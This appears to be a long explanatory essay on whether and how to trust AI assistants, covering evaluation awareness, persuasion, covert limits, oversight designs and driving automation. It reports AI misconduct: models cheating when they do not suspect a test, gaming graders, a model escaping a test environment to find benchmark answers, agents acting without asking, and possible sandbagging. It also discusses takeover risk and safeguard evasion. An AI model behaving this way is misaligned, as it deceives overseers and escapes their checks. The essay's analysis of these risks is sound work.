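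A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model recognises a share r of tests and never cheats in those, but cheats at rate c whenever it doesn't suspect a test. The measured rate is then

measured rate = (1 − r) × c

If a model's measured rate is 0.8 per cent, its true rate, c, is 1.6 per cent if it recognises half the tests and 8 per cent if it recognises nine in ten. If the other models recognised no tests, GPT-6.2 Astra would have to recognise about 80 per cent of them for its true rate to match Claude Fable 5.2's, and over 98 per cent to match Grok 4.7's. Evaluation awareness could therefore easily change the order of the best models, but one of them would have to recognise nearly every test for its true rate to be as high as the worst model's.

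This is a pessimistic calculation, because a model that recognises a test may behave no differently. It may also mistake ordinary work for a test and behave well there too. But more tests of the same kind can't settle the question, since the model may recognise those as well. Records of what agents do in ordinary use would be better evidence.

### Persuasion

If capable AI is dangerously persuasive, the largest models might be much harder to resist. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested this on almost 77,000 people. They had 19 language models argue for positions on 707 political issues, measured how far people's opinions moved, and checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models made.

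Larger models were only modestly more persuasive. Models trained with ten times as much computing power shifted opinions by roughly 1.6 points more on a 100-point scale. How developers and users set a model up mattered more than its size. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual made less difference.

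The methods that made models more persuasive worked mainly by getting them to pack their arguments with information, and they also made the models' claims less accurate. The study doesn't show that the false claims made the models more persuasive. A model told to produce as many facts as possible may run out of true ones. But this is still bad for anyone trying to check an answer, because there are more claims to look up and a larger share of them are wrong.

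It makes sense to be wary of an AI that somebody has set up to persuade, even a fairly weak one. A long list of specific facts isn't a good reason to be less wary, because it may be a product of the methods used to make the AI persuasive. The study covered political opinions, though, and people may be harder to persuade on questions where they can see the consequences of being wrong.

### A chatbot that someone had tampered with

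People may also need to notice when an assistant has stopped working in their interest. Lit, Crowder and colleagues tested this in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025) by asking 15 people to set up a computer for working from home with the help of a new security chatbot. Each person did five tasks, on passwords, firewalls, antivirus software, encryption and screen locks. The chatbot gave sound advice on the first three. For the last two, the researchers secretly replaced it with a version they had trained to give harmful advice, such as choosing a password of three or four characters.

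Eight people followed all the bad advice and four followed some of it. They were most suspicious of the advice to leave the computer unencrypted or to turn off the screen lock, because it clashed with what they already knew or felt was right. They generally accepted advice to run several antivirus programs at once. The chatbot's explanation, that one program might catch what another missed, sounded sensible to them.

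The study is small, and its design encouraged people to comply. Participants couldn't search the internet and were told to base their actions on the chatbot's advice. The participant quoted in the title evidently doubted the advice but followed it anyway, so not everyone who followed bad advice failed to recognise it.

Still, the chatbot ran on Llama 3.2, a model small enough for the researchers' desktop computer. It could mislead people without exceptional intelligence, as long as it gave a plausible reason and they didn't know the subject well. Distrusting only the most capable systems would not have protected these participants, though knowing more about antivirus software might have.

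### Two expert views of the danger

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. He is concerned that training rewards models for scoring well instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

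This concern makes a low rate of cheating less reassuring. A model might avoid cheating because training has made it do the job people want done, or it might do so only where a grader is likely to penalise cheating. Two such models could get the same score in a test and behave very differently where nobody is grading. The concern has some experimental support, as Faisal mentions research published by Anthropic in August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. The three-year timescale is a personal forecast, and none of the tests described here could confirm it.

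Other experts also take the danger seriously. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 specialists in late 2025. On average, they put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI with dangerous capabilities at 21.5 per cent over five years if organisations took no new precautions. These capabilities included deception, persuasion and awareness of its own situation. But "catastrophic" could mean either a million deaths or a loss of 100 billion dollars, and the estimate includes harm by people who misuse AI. It is evidence that experts worry about capable AI in general, but weak evidence of whether a particular assistant deserves trust.

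Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but they expect its effects to arrive at the pace of change in people and organisations. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Epoch's results fit this, since models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgement.

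Part of the disagreement is about how quickly capable AI would gain power. If institutions adopt AI slowly, they have time to discover bad behaviour before much depends on it. But if Christiano is right, an AI could behave well for as long as people were checking, so slow adoption would reveal less than it seemed to. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, makes that possibility harder to dismiss, but it isn't evidence that current models are hiding bad aims.

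### Warranted doubts and the doubts people have

Distrusting an AI simply because it is capable isn't justified. Gray Swan's tests suggest that someone who switched from Claude Fable 5.2 to Gemini 3.8 Flash for safety would get an agent that cheats about 15 times as often. But people have good reason to check open-ended work closely even when a model excels on benchmarks, to be wary of an AI set up to persuade them, and to treat good behaviour in tests as incomplete evidence. It is also reasonable to be more careful with any agent that could do serious damage, even if it rarely goes wrong.

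People distrust AI only partly for these reasons. The surveys described earlier found worries about accuracy, but also about privacy, jobs and the pace of change. The last three can be good reasons to object to AI without being reasons to doubt a particular answer.

Distrust may be better founded among people who use agents heavily, because their complaints are about things agents have reportedly done. The website Reward Hacking in the Wild has collected 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, mostly from online programming communities. The most common specific complaint was overeagerness, in 43 per cent of reports. Destructive actions appeared in 17 per cent and reward hacking in 6 per cent. The reports are unverified, and the site collected only reports of misbehaviour, so they can't show how common misbehaviour is or whether users worry more about incompetence.

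Distrust can also come from a label. In *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues had people choose whom to trust with 10 points, which tripled once invested. Bots built on GPT-4o returned about 19 of the 30 points on average, and human partners returned about 11. When nobody knew who was a bot, people chose the two about equally often. When the game labelled the bots, people avoided them at first, then came to favour them over human partners as they saw what each returned. The label made people suspicious before they had any evidence, but it also let them learn which kind of partner deserved their trust.

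## Ways to limit an assistant and what each prevents

Users' distrust is an unreliable safeguard because it often has little to do with the mistakes an assistant makes. Developers can instead build limits into the assistant. They can withhold knowledge, pass risky requests to a weaker model, stop the assistant from acting on its own, replace some of its judgment with fixed rules, or cap its overall ability. Some of these limits help users know what to expect from the assistant, while others only make it worse at some tasks.

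### Removing knowledge

A developer can leave dangerous material out of a model's training to make the model less useful to criminals. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the developer can't monitor what people ask a downloaded copy or recall it.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. As Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports, the company removed material about cyberattacks from training. It then ran an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

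| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But the released model still solves most of the tasks, and the cuts undid only about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* suggests one reason. K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training, so the cuts could not remove anything K3 had already learned. General programming skill probably explains much of the rest, since exploiting a flaw takes much the same understanding as fixing one. Removing knowledge may work better for subjects that depend on specific facts, such as how to make a particular poison.

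It is unclear how much, if at all, the cuts weakened K3.1 Pro at ordinary programming. It scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 per cent. That is a strong result, but Moonshot would have to publish the uncut version's score to show the effect of the cuts. Their benefit also depends on what other developers release. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, scored 85.7 per cent on the hacking test, so an attacker could download that instead.

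Removing knowledge also doesn't change how a model behaves. In August, K3 escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. A model that knows less about cyberattacks may be just as likely to try to cheat.

Users get no sign that this kind of limit is in force. A security engineer testing their own company's network would see somewhat more failures scattered among the successes, so the limit makes K3.1 Pro weaker without making it more predictable. Users of an assistant confined to official medicine leaflets, by contrast, can find out what the leaflets cover.

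### Passing risky requests to a weaker model

Another approach is to leave a model's dangerous abilities in place but try to stop the public from using them, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted, is available as Claude Mythos 5 to a small group that includes cyberdefenders.

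Small AI systems called classifiers check every request to Fable 5. If one detects a restricted subject, a less capable Claude Opus model answers instead. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* lists the restricted subjects, which include offensive hacking, much of the biology that could serve both medicine and weapons, and some work on building advanced language models. Users see a notice of the switch and a label naming the model that answered. They can choose to have the conversation pause instead of switching models.

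At launch, at least 95 per cent of sessions ran without a switch, according to Fortune (2026), but the switches fell heavily on people with biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that many would be harmless. The company thought the alternative was delaying the whole release by weeks or months. In August it retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related switches by about 85 per cent in its tests. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a switch, so professional biologists and drug developers can't rely on Fable 5 for their research.

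Routing works only on requests that the classifiers catch. After Amazon reported a way round the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks that technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but attackers will presumably look for others. Routing also doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes, and the weaker model may make more of them.

Users can't always predict when they will be switched to a weaker model. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch. A label shows users that the weaker model wrote the answer, which is a reason to check it more carefully.

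### A limit that users could not see

Under one limit in place at launch, Fable 5 would still answer requests for help with developing advanced AI, but Anthropic would deliberately weaken the answers without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company described this limit in a paragraph of the model's 319-page safety report and expected it to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic.

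*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) explains why such a small share could still matter. Ready runs a travel app and trains some of its AI components. A bad answer about those components might mean that the model was confused, that the problem had no solution, or that a hidden restriction had taken effect, and Ready could not tell which.

Suppose Fable 5 normally gives a bad answer 5 per cent of the time, and always gives one when restricted. If the restriction applied to 3 of 10,000 typical requests, it would cause 3 bad answers, compared with about 500 from ordinary mistakes. But if it applied to 20 of every 100 requests from one developer, it would cause 20 of that developer's 24 bad answers. Since nobody would know whether the restriction applied to them, even people it never affected would have reason to doubt their answers.

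A hidden limit makes an assistant weaker and less predictable. What users have learned about when the assistant makes mistakes becomes less reliable, because it can deliberately give a poor answer to the same kind of question it has answered well before.

Anthropic apologised and reversed the policy the day after the launch. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that flagged requests would now visibly go to Opus 4.8. That answers Ready's complaint about secrecy, but not an objection from Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai. Howard pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for advanced AI research while restricting everyone else, so AI would keep advancing and Anthropic would gain power over its rivals.

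### Assistants that advise but do not act

Another kind of limit stops an assistant from acting without restricting what it knows. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012). After working out which action would best achieve some aim, an "agent" carries it out, while a "tool" only shows the user the action, its likely consequences and some alternatives. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which plans a route and leaves the driving to the user.

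Unlike the flight computer near Cali, a tool can't do damage before anyone has a chance to object, but it can still give bad advice. The tampered security chatbot couldn't change any settings, yet most participants followed at least some of its harmful instructions.

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would displace tools. People are slow, so a company that stops asking them to approve each step gains an advantage over its competitors. Agents may also become more intelligent than tools, because choosing which data to study or which experiment to run is itself an action, and a system that makes such choices can learn from the results.

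The commercial part of this argument has held up well. Coding agents are now popular, and Anthropic has made a mode with far fewer permission requests the default in its own coding agent. But the commercial pressure is weaker where people want only an opinion. For example, a doctor checking a diagnosis gains little from an assistant that can also prescribe drugs.

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes limiting each system to a narrow task. One service might translate documents while another designs circuits, each with a fixed budget of time and computing power. Drexler argues that such services could together do everything a general agent could, without any one system pursuing long-term goals of its own. Users of a narrow service also know what it is for. But someone has to combine the services, and mistakes can arise where they connect. General-purpose models now do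 many jobs that once needed separate systems, so developers have largely moved away from this design.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals and be built only to understand the world. One part would generate theories that might explain the data. Another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability instead of a single confident answer. If several theories fitted the data equally well but predicted different side effects for a drug, the answer would show that uncertainty.

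Such a system could also act as a check on agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate

P(harm | action, data)

which is the probability that the action would cause harm, given what is known. It would block the action if this probability was above a set threshold. With a threshold of 1 per cent, for example, it would allow an action with a 0.2 per cent chance of harm and block one with a 3 per cent chance.

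The paper describes a design, not a working system, and Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop it. If the system worked, its honest probabilities would help users decide which answers to check. But a person or another program could make it part of an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and then taking that action. Its safety would therefore depend partly on who used it and how.

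### Approving plans and steps

Between a tool and a fully independent agent is an assistant that acts only with permission. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested this with 248 people and an assistant built on the older model GPT-3.5. It wrote a plan for each of six everyday tasks, then carried out the plan in a simulation. Some people could edit the plan first, some could approve or correct each step as it happened, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. The table shows how often the assistant achieved the right result on three of the tasks and on average:

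| Task | Fully automatic | People approve steps | People edit plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Setting an alarm | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Planning a trip to Japan | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The averages did not differ significantly, because people fixed some mistakes and introduced others. The plan for the currency trades put both trades into one step, so the assistant made only one of them unless somebody split the step. The plan for the alarm was already correct, and editing it made the results worse. In the Japan task, the plan was sound, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who approved each step got the right trip more often than the automatic version did, but more than three-quarters of their trips were still wrong.

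Taking part in planning or carrying out the steps did not improve people's judgement of when to trust the assistant. The plans looked sensible, and between 80 and 89 per cent of people who could not edit the currency plan trusted it, although it always failed. But the study's measure of calibrated trust is too strict on some tasks. It counted trust in the plan for a credit card payment as a mistake because the plan was imperfect, yet the fully automatic assistant made that payment correctly 78 per cent of the time.

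Involving people in approving plans also made the work more mentally demanding and left them less confident. Better models probably write fewer faulty plans than GPT-3.5 did, so people would have less to fix and more good plans they could make worse.

Asking for approval only before certain actions could avoid much of this effort. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. After each of five tasks, the students rated on a five-point scale how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting:

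| Task | Wanted it to ask first | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a payment deadline in files | 2.85 | 3.90 |
| Writing and sending an email to a professor | 4.65 | 3.10 |
| Comparing internship offers | 2.50 | 3.95 |
| Planning a two-day schedule | 2.55 | 3.85 |
| Checking which assignment file to submit | 2.40 | 3.80 |

A student could have lost marks if the agent had chosen the wrong assignment file, but the agent only recommended a file, and the student could check it before submitting. Nobody could take back the email once the agent had sent it, and all 20 students mentioned that it had done so without asking. One student said the agent should have paused, even though that student had told it to send the message.

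Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning that people regret letting an agent act even though it did the job well. The email task supports this only partly, because students also rated it the least successful of the five tasks. It scored 3.70 out of 5, compared with at least 4.30 for the others, so some of their regret may have been about the email itself. The study also can't show how common the feeling is, because it included only 20 students from one university.

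Still, "ask before sending anything to another person" is a limit users can easily understand and notice. It leaves the agent free to do most of its work, and asking less often may help keep people from approving requests out of habit. But it would not prevent every unwelcome surprise. Eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a schedule to their folder, though this was harmless.

### Fixed rules and judgment

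A developer also has to decide how much discretion to give an assistant. An assistant that follows a rule such as "never state a dose" is easy to predict and check. One that uses judgment might give the dose to a nurse and withhold it from someone in distress, which may be better for both people but harder for them to predict.

Anthropic sets out this trade-off in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Rules make behaviour more transparent and predictable, make violations easier to spot, and make it harder for users to talk a model into behaving badly. But nobody can write rules for every situation, and following a rule rigidly can defeat its purpose. Anthropic also worries that a badly chosen rule may teach a model to care more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. One example is a rule to always recommend professional help when a conversation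 turns emotional, even when that doesn't help the person.

Anthropic therefore relies mostly on judgment and keeps firm rules for a few cases where a mistake could be catastrophic, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, also combines judgment with firm rules, but puts more emphasis on who may change which behaviours. Developers and users can't override its most basic rules but can change many defaults, so a business using an OpenAI model can find out which behaviours it can set.

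The biology safeguards on Fable 5 show how much harmless use a crude rule can block. Their classifier learns from a written set of rules, and most of the improvement in August came from rewriting those rules to describe harmless uses in detail. With that change, Anthropic chose to allow most of what the cruder version had blocked. A strict rule against discussing toxins would also have hindered work like that behind captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed from components of snake venom, as Anthropic points out.

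Rules prevent some errors of judgment and some manipulation, but only if the model follows them. Training a model on a written rule makes it more likely to follow the rule but doesn't guarantee that it will. A separate classifier can enforce a rule more reliably, though it will apply the rule to harmless cases too.

Publishing the rules lets users look up what an assistant should do, but few will read a long document before asking a question. It helps more if the assistant explains a refusal when it happens. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should be open about declining and should not pass off a weakened answer as a full one. The hidden limit on Fable 5 produced almost exactly this kind of disguised answer, although Anthropic imposed the limit instead of leaving the choice to the model.

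### A ceiling on overall ability

The broadest limit would cap how capable AI becomes. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman (30 November 2026), proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the plan calls for AI labs to agree on them.

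Such an agreement needs a measure of ability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of pieces of text, usually words or parts of words, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of 1 in 8 has a perplexity of 8, which falls to 4 if the probability rises to 1 in 4. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that learning to predict a very large body of data is the main source of modern AI's intelligence, so progress on prediction is key to understanding progress in AI.

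Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the attempt to find a shared measure but doubts that this one would work on its own. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he explains that it covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code by being rewarded for good results. He objects that the measure therefore misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

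Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same pretraining as K3, so a limit based on pretraining would treat the two alike, even though K3.1 Pro solves 81 per cent of the hacking tasks and K3 solves 33.3 per cent. A company could also get around such a limit by leaving certain text out of pretraining and training the model on it later.

The push towards reinforcement learning could be worse than a loophole if Paul Christiano is right that such training teaches models to game their grading. Testing finished models as well would help, but a model that recognised the tests might deliberately underperform.

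Downes (2026), in a commentary that shares the proposal's title, *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh if companies really must stop until their safeguards are ready. But the objection has some force, because in the version Kaplan attributes to Pachocki, each company would adopt the limits individually and might be tempted to decide that its own safeguards were good enough.

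A ceiling on capability is meant to stop AI from becoming too capable for people to understand and control. Misuse, cheating and ordinary mistakes would all still be possible below it. The proposal is too new for anyone to have measured its drawbacks, which could include losing scientific discoveries that a more capable model would have made. A ceiling also wouldn't make an assistant more predictable to its users. Someone asking about a drug dose could know exactly where the ceiling was and still not know whether the answer was right.

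## Weighing safety gains against lost capability

A limit on an assistant may prevent harm, but it also rules out some useful work. Whether the limit is worth having depends on how much harm it prevents, how much the lost work matters, and what people do when the assistant won't help.

### A comparison with four quantities

Let n be the number of tasks an assistant handles, e the share it gets wrong, k the share of those errors that somebody catches, and H the harm done by each error that nobody catches. If every handled task is worth 1 and people can fix the errors they catch at no cost, then

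net value = n − n·e·(1 − k)·H

H is in the same units as the value of a task, so if H is 10, one uncaught error cancels out the value of ten tasks.

In this example with invented numbers, two assistants face the same 100 tasks. The capable assistant handles all of them. The limited one handles only 60, but its users check it much more effectively.

| | Capable assistant | Limited assistant |
|---|---|---|
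| Tasks handled | 100 | 60 |
| Error rate | 2% | 6% |
| Errors made | 2 | 3.6 |
| Share of errors caught | 30% | 90% |
| Uncaught errors | 1.4 | 0.36 |

If nobody does the other 40 tasks, the capable assistant is worth 100 − 1.4H and the limited one 60 − 0.36H, where H is the harm from an uncaught error. These are equal when H is 40/1.04, or about 38, and the limited assistant is better only when H is higher. The capable assistant does more harm than good when H is above about 71, and the limited one does when H is above about 167.

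The limited assistant's advantage depends heavily on its users catching 90 per cent of its errors. It makes more errors than the capable assistant, so if users caught only 60 per cent of them, 1.44 would get through, and the capable assistant would be better at any level of harm. Catching 90 per cent is optimistic, given that people in Shaw and Nave's experiment followed 80 per cent of a chatbot's wrong answers. If the effort of extra checking reduces the value of each task by a tenth, the break-even point rises from 38 to 44.

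Average error rates can also hide a better option. Suppose the limited assistant handles the 60 easiest tasks, and the capable assistant makes only 0.3 of its 2 errors on those tasks. If users catch 30 per cent of these errors, 0.21 get through, fewer than the limited assistant's 0.36. In that case, the limited assistant is safer only because it doesn't attempt the 40 hard tasks. The developer could do better by keeping the capable assistant and having it decline those tasks.

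### What people do with the excluded tasks

People may do the other 40 tasks themselves or take them to a product without the limit. The next table also assumes, using invented numbers, that doing a task yourself uses up half its value in time and effort, and that users catch 30 per cent of an unrestricted product's errors.

| What happens to the other 40 tasks | Value before harm | Uncaught errors | Limited assistant is better if an uncaught error costs |
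|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody does them | 60 | 0.36 | More than 38 |
| People do them and leave errors in 1% | 80 | 0.76 | More than 31 |
| People do them and leave errors in 5% | 80 | 2.36 | Never |
| An unrestricted product does them, with errors in 2% | 100 | 0.92 | Any amount |
| An unrestricted product does them, with errors in 5% | 100 | 1.76 | Never |

With the capable assistant, 1.4 errors go uncaught. If people leave errors in more than 2.6 per cent of the tasks they do themselves, the limit raises the total number of uncaught errors above 1.4. High stakes are then a reason to remove the limit, because each extra error does more harm.

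Switching to another product can work well if people use it only for the excluded tasks and it is as good as the capable assistant. But the 0.92 figure assumes that all tasks are equally hard. If both products make 1.7 of their 2 errors on the excluded tasks, the total rises to 1.55. Using two products may also be a nuisance. Someone who moves all 100 tasks to a product that errs 5 per cent of the time will have 3.5 uncaught errors, two and a half times as many as with the capable assistant.

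Users have more reason to switch to an assistant without the limit when others bear the harm. Suppose an uncaught error does 60 units of harm, only 10 of which fall on the user. If we count all the harm, the limited assistant is worth about 38 and the capable one 16. If we count only the user's share, the limited assistant is worth about 56 and the capable one 86. A self-interested user will therefore look for a product without the limit, even though the limit does more good than harm overall.

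### Cars that need a watching driver

Driving is a useful test of this reasoning because cars with different amounts of automation use the same roads and crashes are recorded. Partial automation, or Level 2 on the industry's usual scale, steers and controls speed, but a driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. At Level 4, the car does all the driving under certain conditions, such as within a mapped part of a city, and nobody has to watch. Level 5, which would work anywhere, does not yet exist.

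Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, tried driver assistance first. In 2012 it lent employees cars that could drive themselves on motorways. The employees had promised to pay attention and knew that cameras were recording them, but they soon trusted the system too much, according to the project's monthly report for October 2015. One turned round at 65 miles per hour to look in the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone. The team also doubted that an inattentive driver would understand the situation well enough to take over, so it abandoned driver assistance and concentrated on cars that needed no driver.

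Later research supports the team's worry. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, studied people driving with Volvo's Pilot Assist. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that they ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with the system on than when driving without it. Two of the three groups of drivers were also more likely to be distracted in the second half of their month with the car than in the first. The system required drivers to keep their hands on the steering wheel, but this evidently didn't keep them attentive to the road.

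Carmakers could do more to keep drivers attentive. In IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024), 11 of the 14 systems tested had poor safeguards against misuse and inattention, and only one earned an acceptable rating.

### Partial automation and crashes

Distraction matters less if the automation prevents more crashes than it causes, but IIHS (2024) found little evidence that partial automation prevents any. The institute and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, compared BMW and Nissan cars fitted with different combinations of features. Nissan Rogues with two simpler features, collision warnings and automatic emergency braking that activates only when a crash looks likely, had 8 per cent fewer claims for damage to other people's property. Adding partial automation brought no further reduction.

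But most insurance claims come from low-speed collisions, and drivers use partial automation mainly on motorways, so the claims data could hide a benefit. Cicchino's *Convenience or safety system?* (2024) therefore used police reports from 17 states to study the kinds of crash that partial automation should prevent. The results seemed favourable at first. Nissan Rogues with warnings and automatic braking hit the vehicle in front 49 per cent less often than Rogues with no crash-avoidance features, and Rogues with ProPILOT Assist did so 62 per cent less often.

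However, the advantage was just as large on slow roads, where drivers would rarely have had the system on, so something else about the cars or their owners probably explained it. Headlights may be one reason, since Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good ones and the difference in crash rates was greatest in the dark. Partial automation made no significant difference to how often the BMWs drifted out of their lane and crashed.

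Cicchino concludes that people should think of partial automation as a convenience unless strong evidence of a safety benefit appears. That seems right for these cars, but they were between five and eleven years old, and newer systems may do better. The study also could not tell whether the system was on when a car crashed, and it doesn't show that partial automation causes crashes. Drivers may have become less attentive while the system prevented about as many crashes as their inattention caused, or they may have used it too rarely for either effect to matter much.

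### The dispute over "Autopilot"

A system's name can also encourage drivers to stop watching the road. In December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ruled that Tesla had misled customers with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving", because its cars could not drive themselves. Tesla's website had described a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

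An administrative judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The DMV instead gave the company 60 days to act on the name "Autopilot". California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) announced in February that Tesla had stopped using the name in its Californian marketing and avoided the suspension. Tesla had already changed the other disputed name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

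Tesla still disputes the ruling, calling it "factually wrong", and wants to use both names again, according to ArcaMax. heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling* reports that the company objects to being portrayed as a fraud.

A more modest name may be more accurate without making drivers much more careful. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports a survey of regular users in which 42 per cent of people with Autopilot were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, compared with 53 per cent of people with Cadillac's Super Cruise and only 12 per cent of those with ProPILOT Assist. "Super Cruise" sounds less like a self-driving car than "ProPILOT" does, so the names can't explain the difference between Super Cruise and ProPILOT Assist users. How the systems work may matter more,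 since Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel and the ProPILOT Assist of that period did not. The owners may also have differed in other ways.

### How often driverless cars crash

Waymo's cars carry passengers without a driver to catch the cars' errors, so they can be safer than human drivers only by making fewer serious errors.

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) compares driverless cars with human drivers. Until a rule change in 2025, self-driving car companies had to report even minor crashes to the federal government, while people leave about half of theirs unreported, so comparing raw counts from before then would make driverless cars look worse than they are. The researchers removed duplicate reports, incidents off public roads and cases where the automation was off, then judged which of the remaining crashes a reasonable person would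 have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes, 22 per cent met that standard, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars with no driver.

Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver between 2021 and 2024. Per mile, they had 68 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers in the same places, and 81 per cent fewer crashes that caused injuries. The reduction in all crashes was 76 per cent in Phoenix and 71 per cent in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, the crash rate was 4 per cent higher than for human drivers, though the sample there was small. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody can tell from these data whether other companies' cars are as safe.

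The latest figures from Waymo (2026), published in September, cover 271.3 million miles up to the end of June:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. It takes the human crash rates from police records, excludes motorways, and adjusts for the level of danger in the areas where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also adjusts for the 32 per cent that people don't report. An earlier analysis by crash type, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and was published in a scientific journal.

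Waymo has an interest in the result, but the independent study found almost the same reduction in injury crashes. Both analyses still depend on Waymo's mileage figures. The figure for serious crashes is less certain than the others because Waymo's cars had only about 3, where human drivers would have had about 58. Injury crashes at junctions fell by 96 per cent, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48 per cent, perhaps because Waymo's cars can do less to avoid being hit from behind.

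The human drivers in this comparison include people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. An alert driver in a new car with automatic braking would be harder to beat. Quartz (2026) also notes that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand. The figures therefore support automated driving on such roads, but don't show that it would be as safe elsewhere. They also can't be compared directly with the partial automation results, because those studies compared similar cars with and without a feature, while Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in general.

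### Which cars people trust

American drivers nevertheless put more trust in cars that do less. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) surveyed about 2,000 people a year. They watched a video about the levels of automation and rated how far they would trust each one to make a crash less likely. Level 2 was the most trusted, and trust in it grew over the period, while trust in Levels 4 and 5 fell. In 2025, drivers were also much more worried about full automation:

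| Drivers very or extremely concerned about | Level 2 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | 47.2% | 80.6% |
| Cost | 46.8% | 71.7% |
| Hacking | 36.0% | 68.1% |
| Data privacy | 39.6% | 61.4% |

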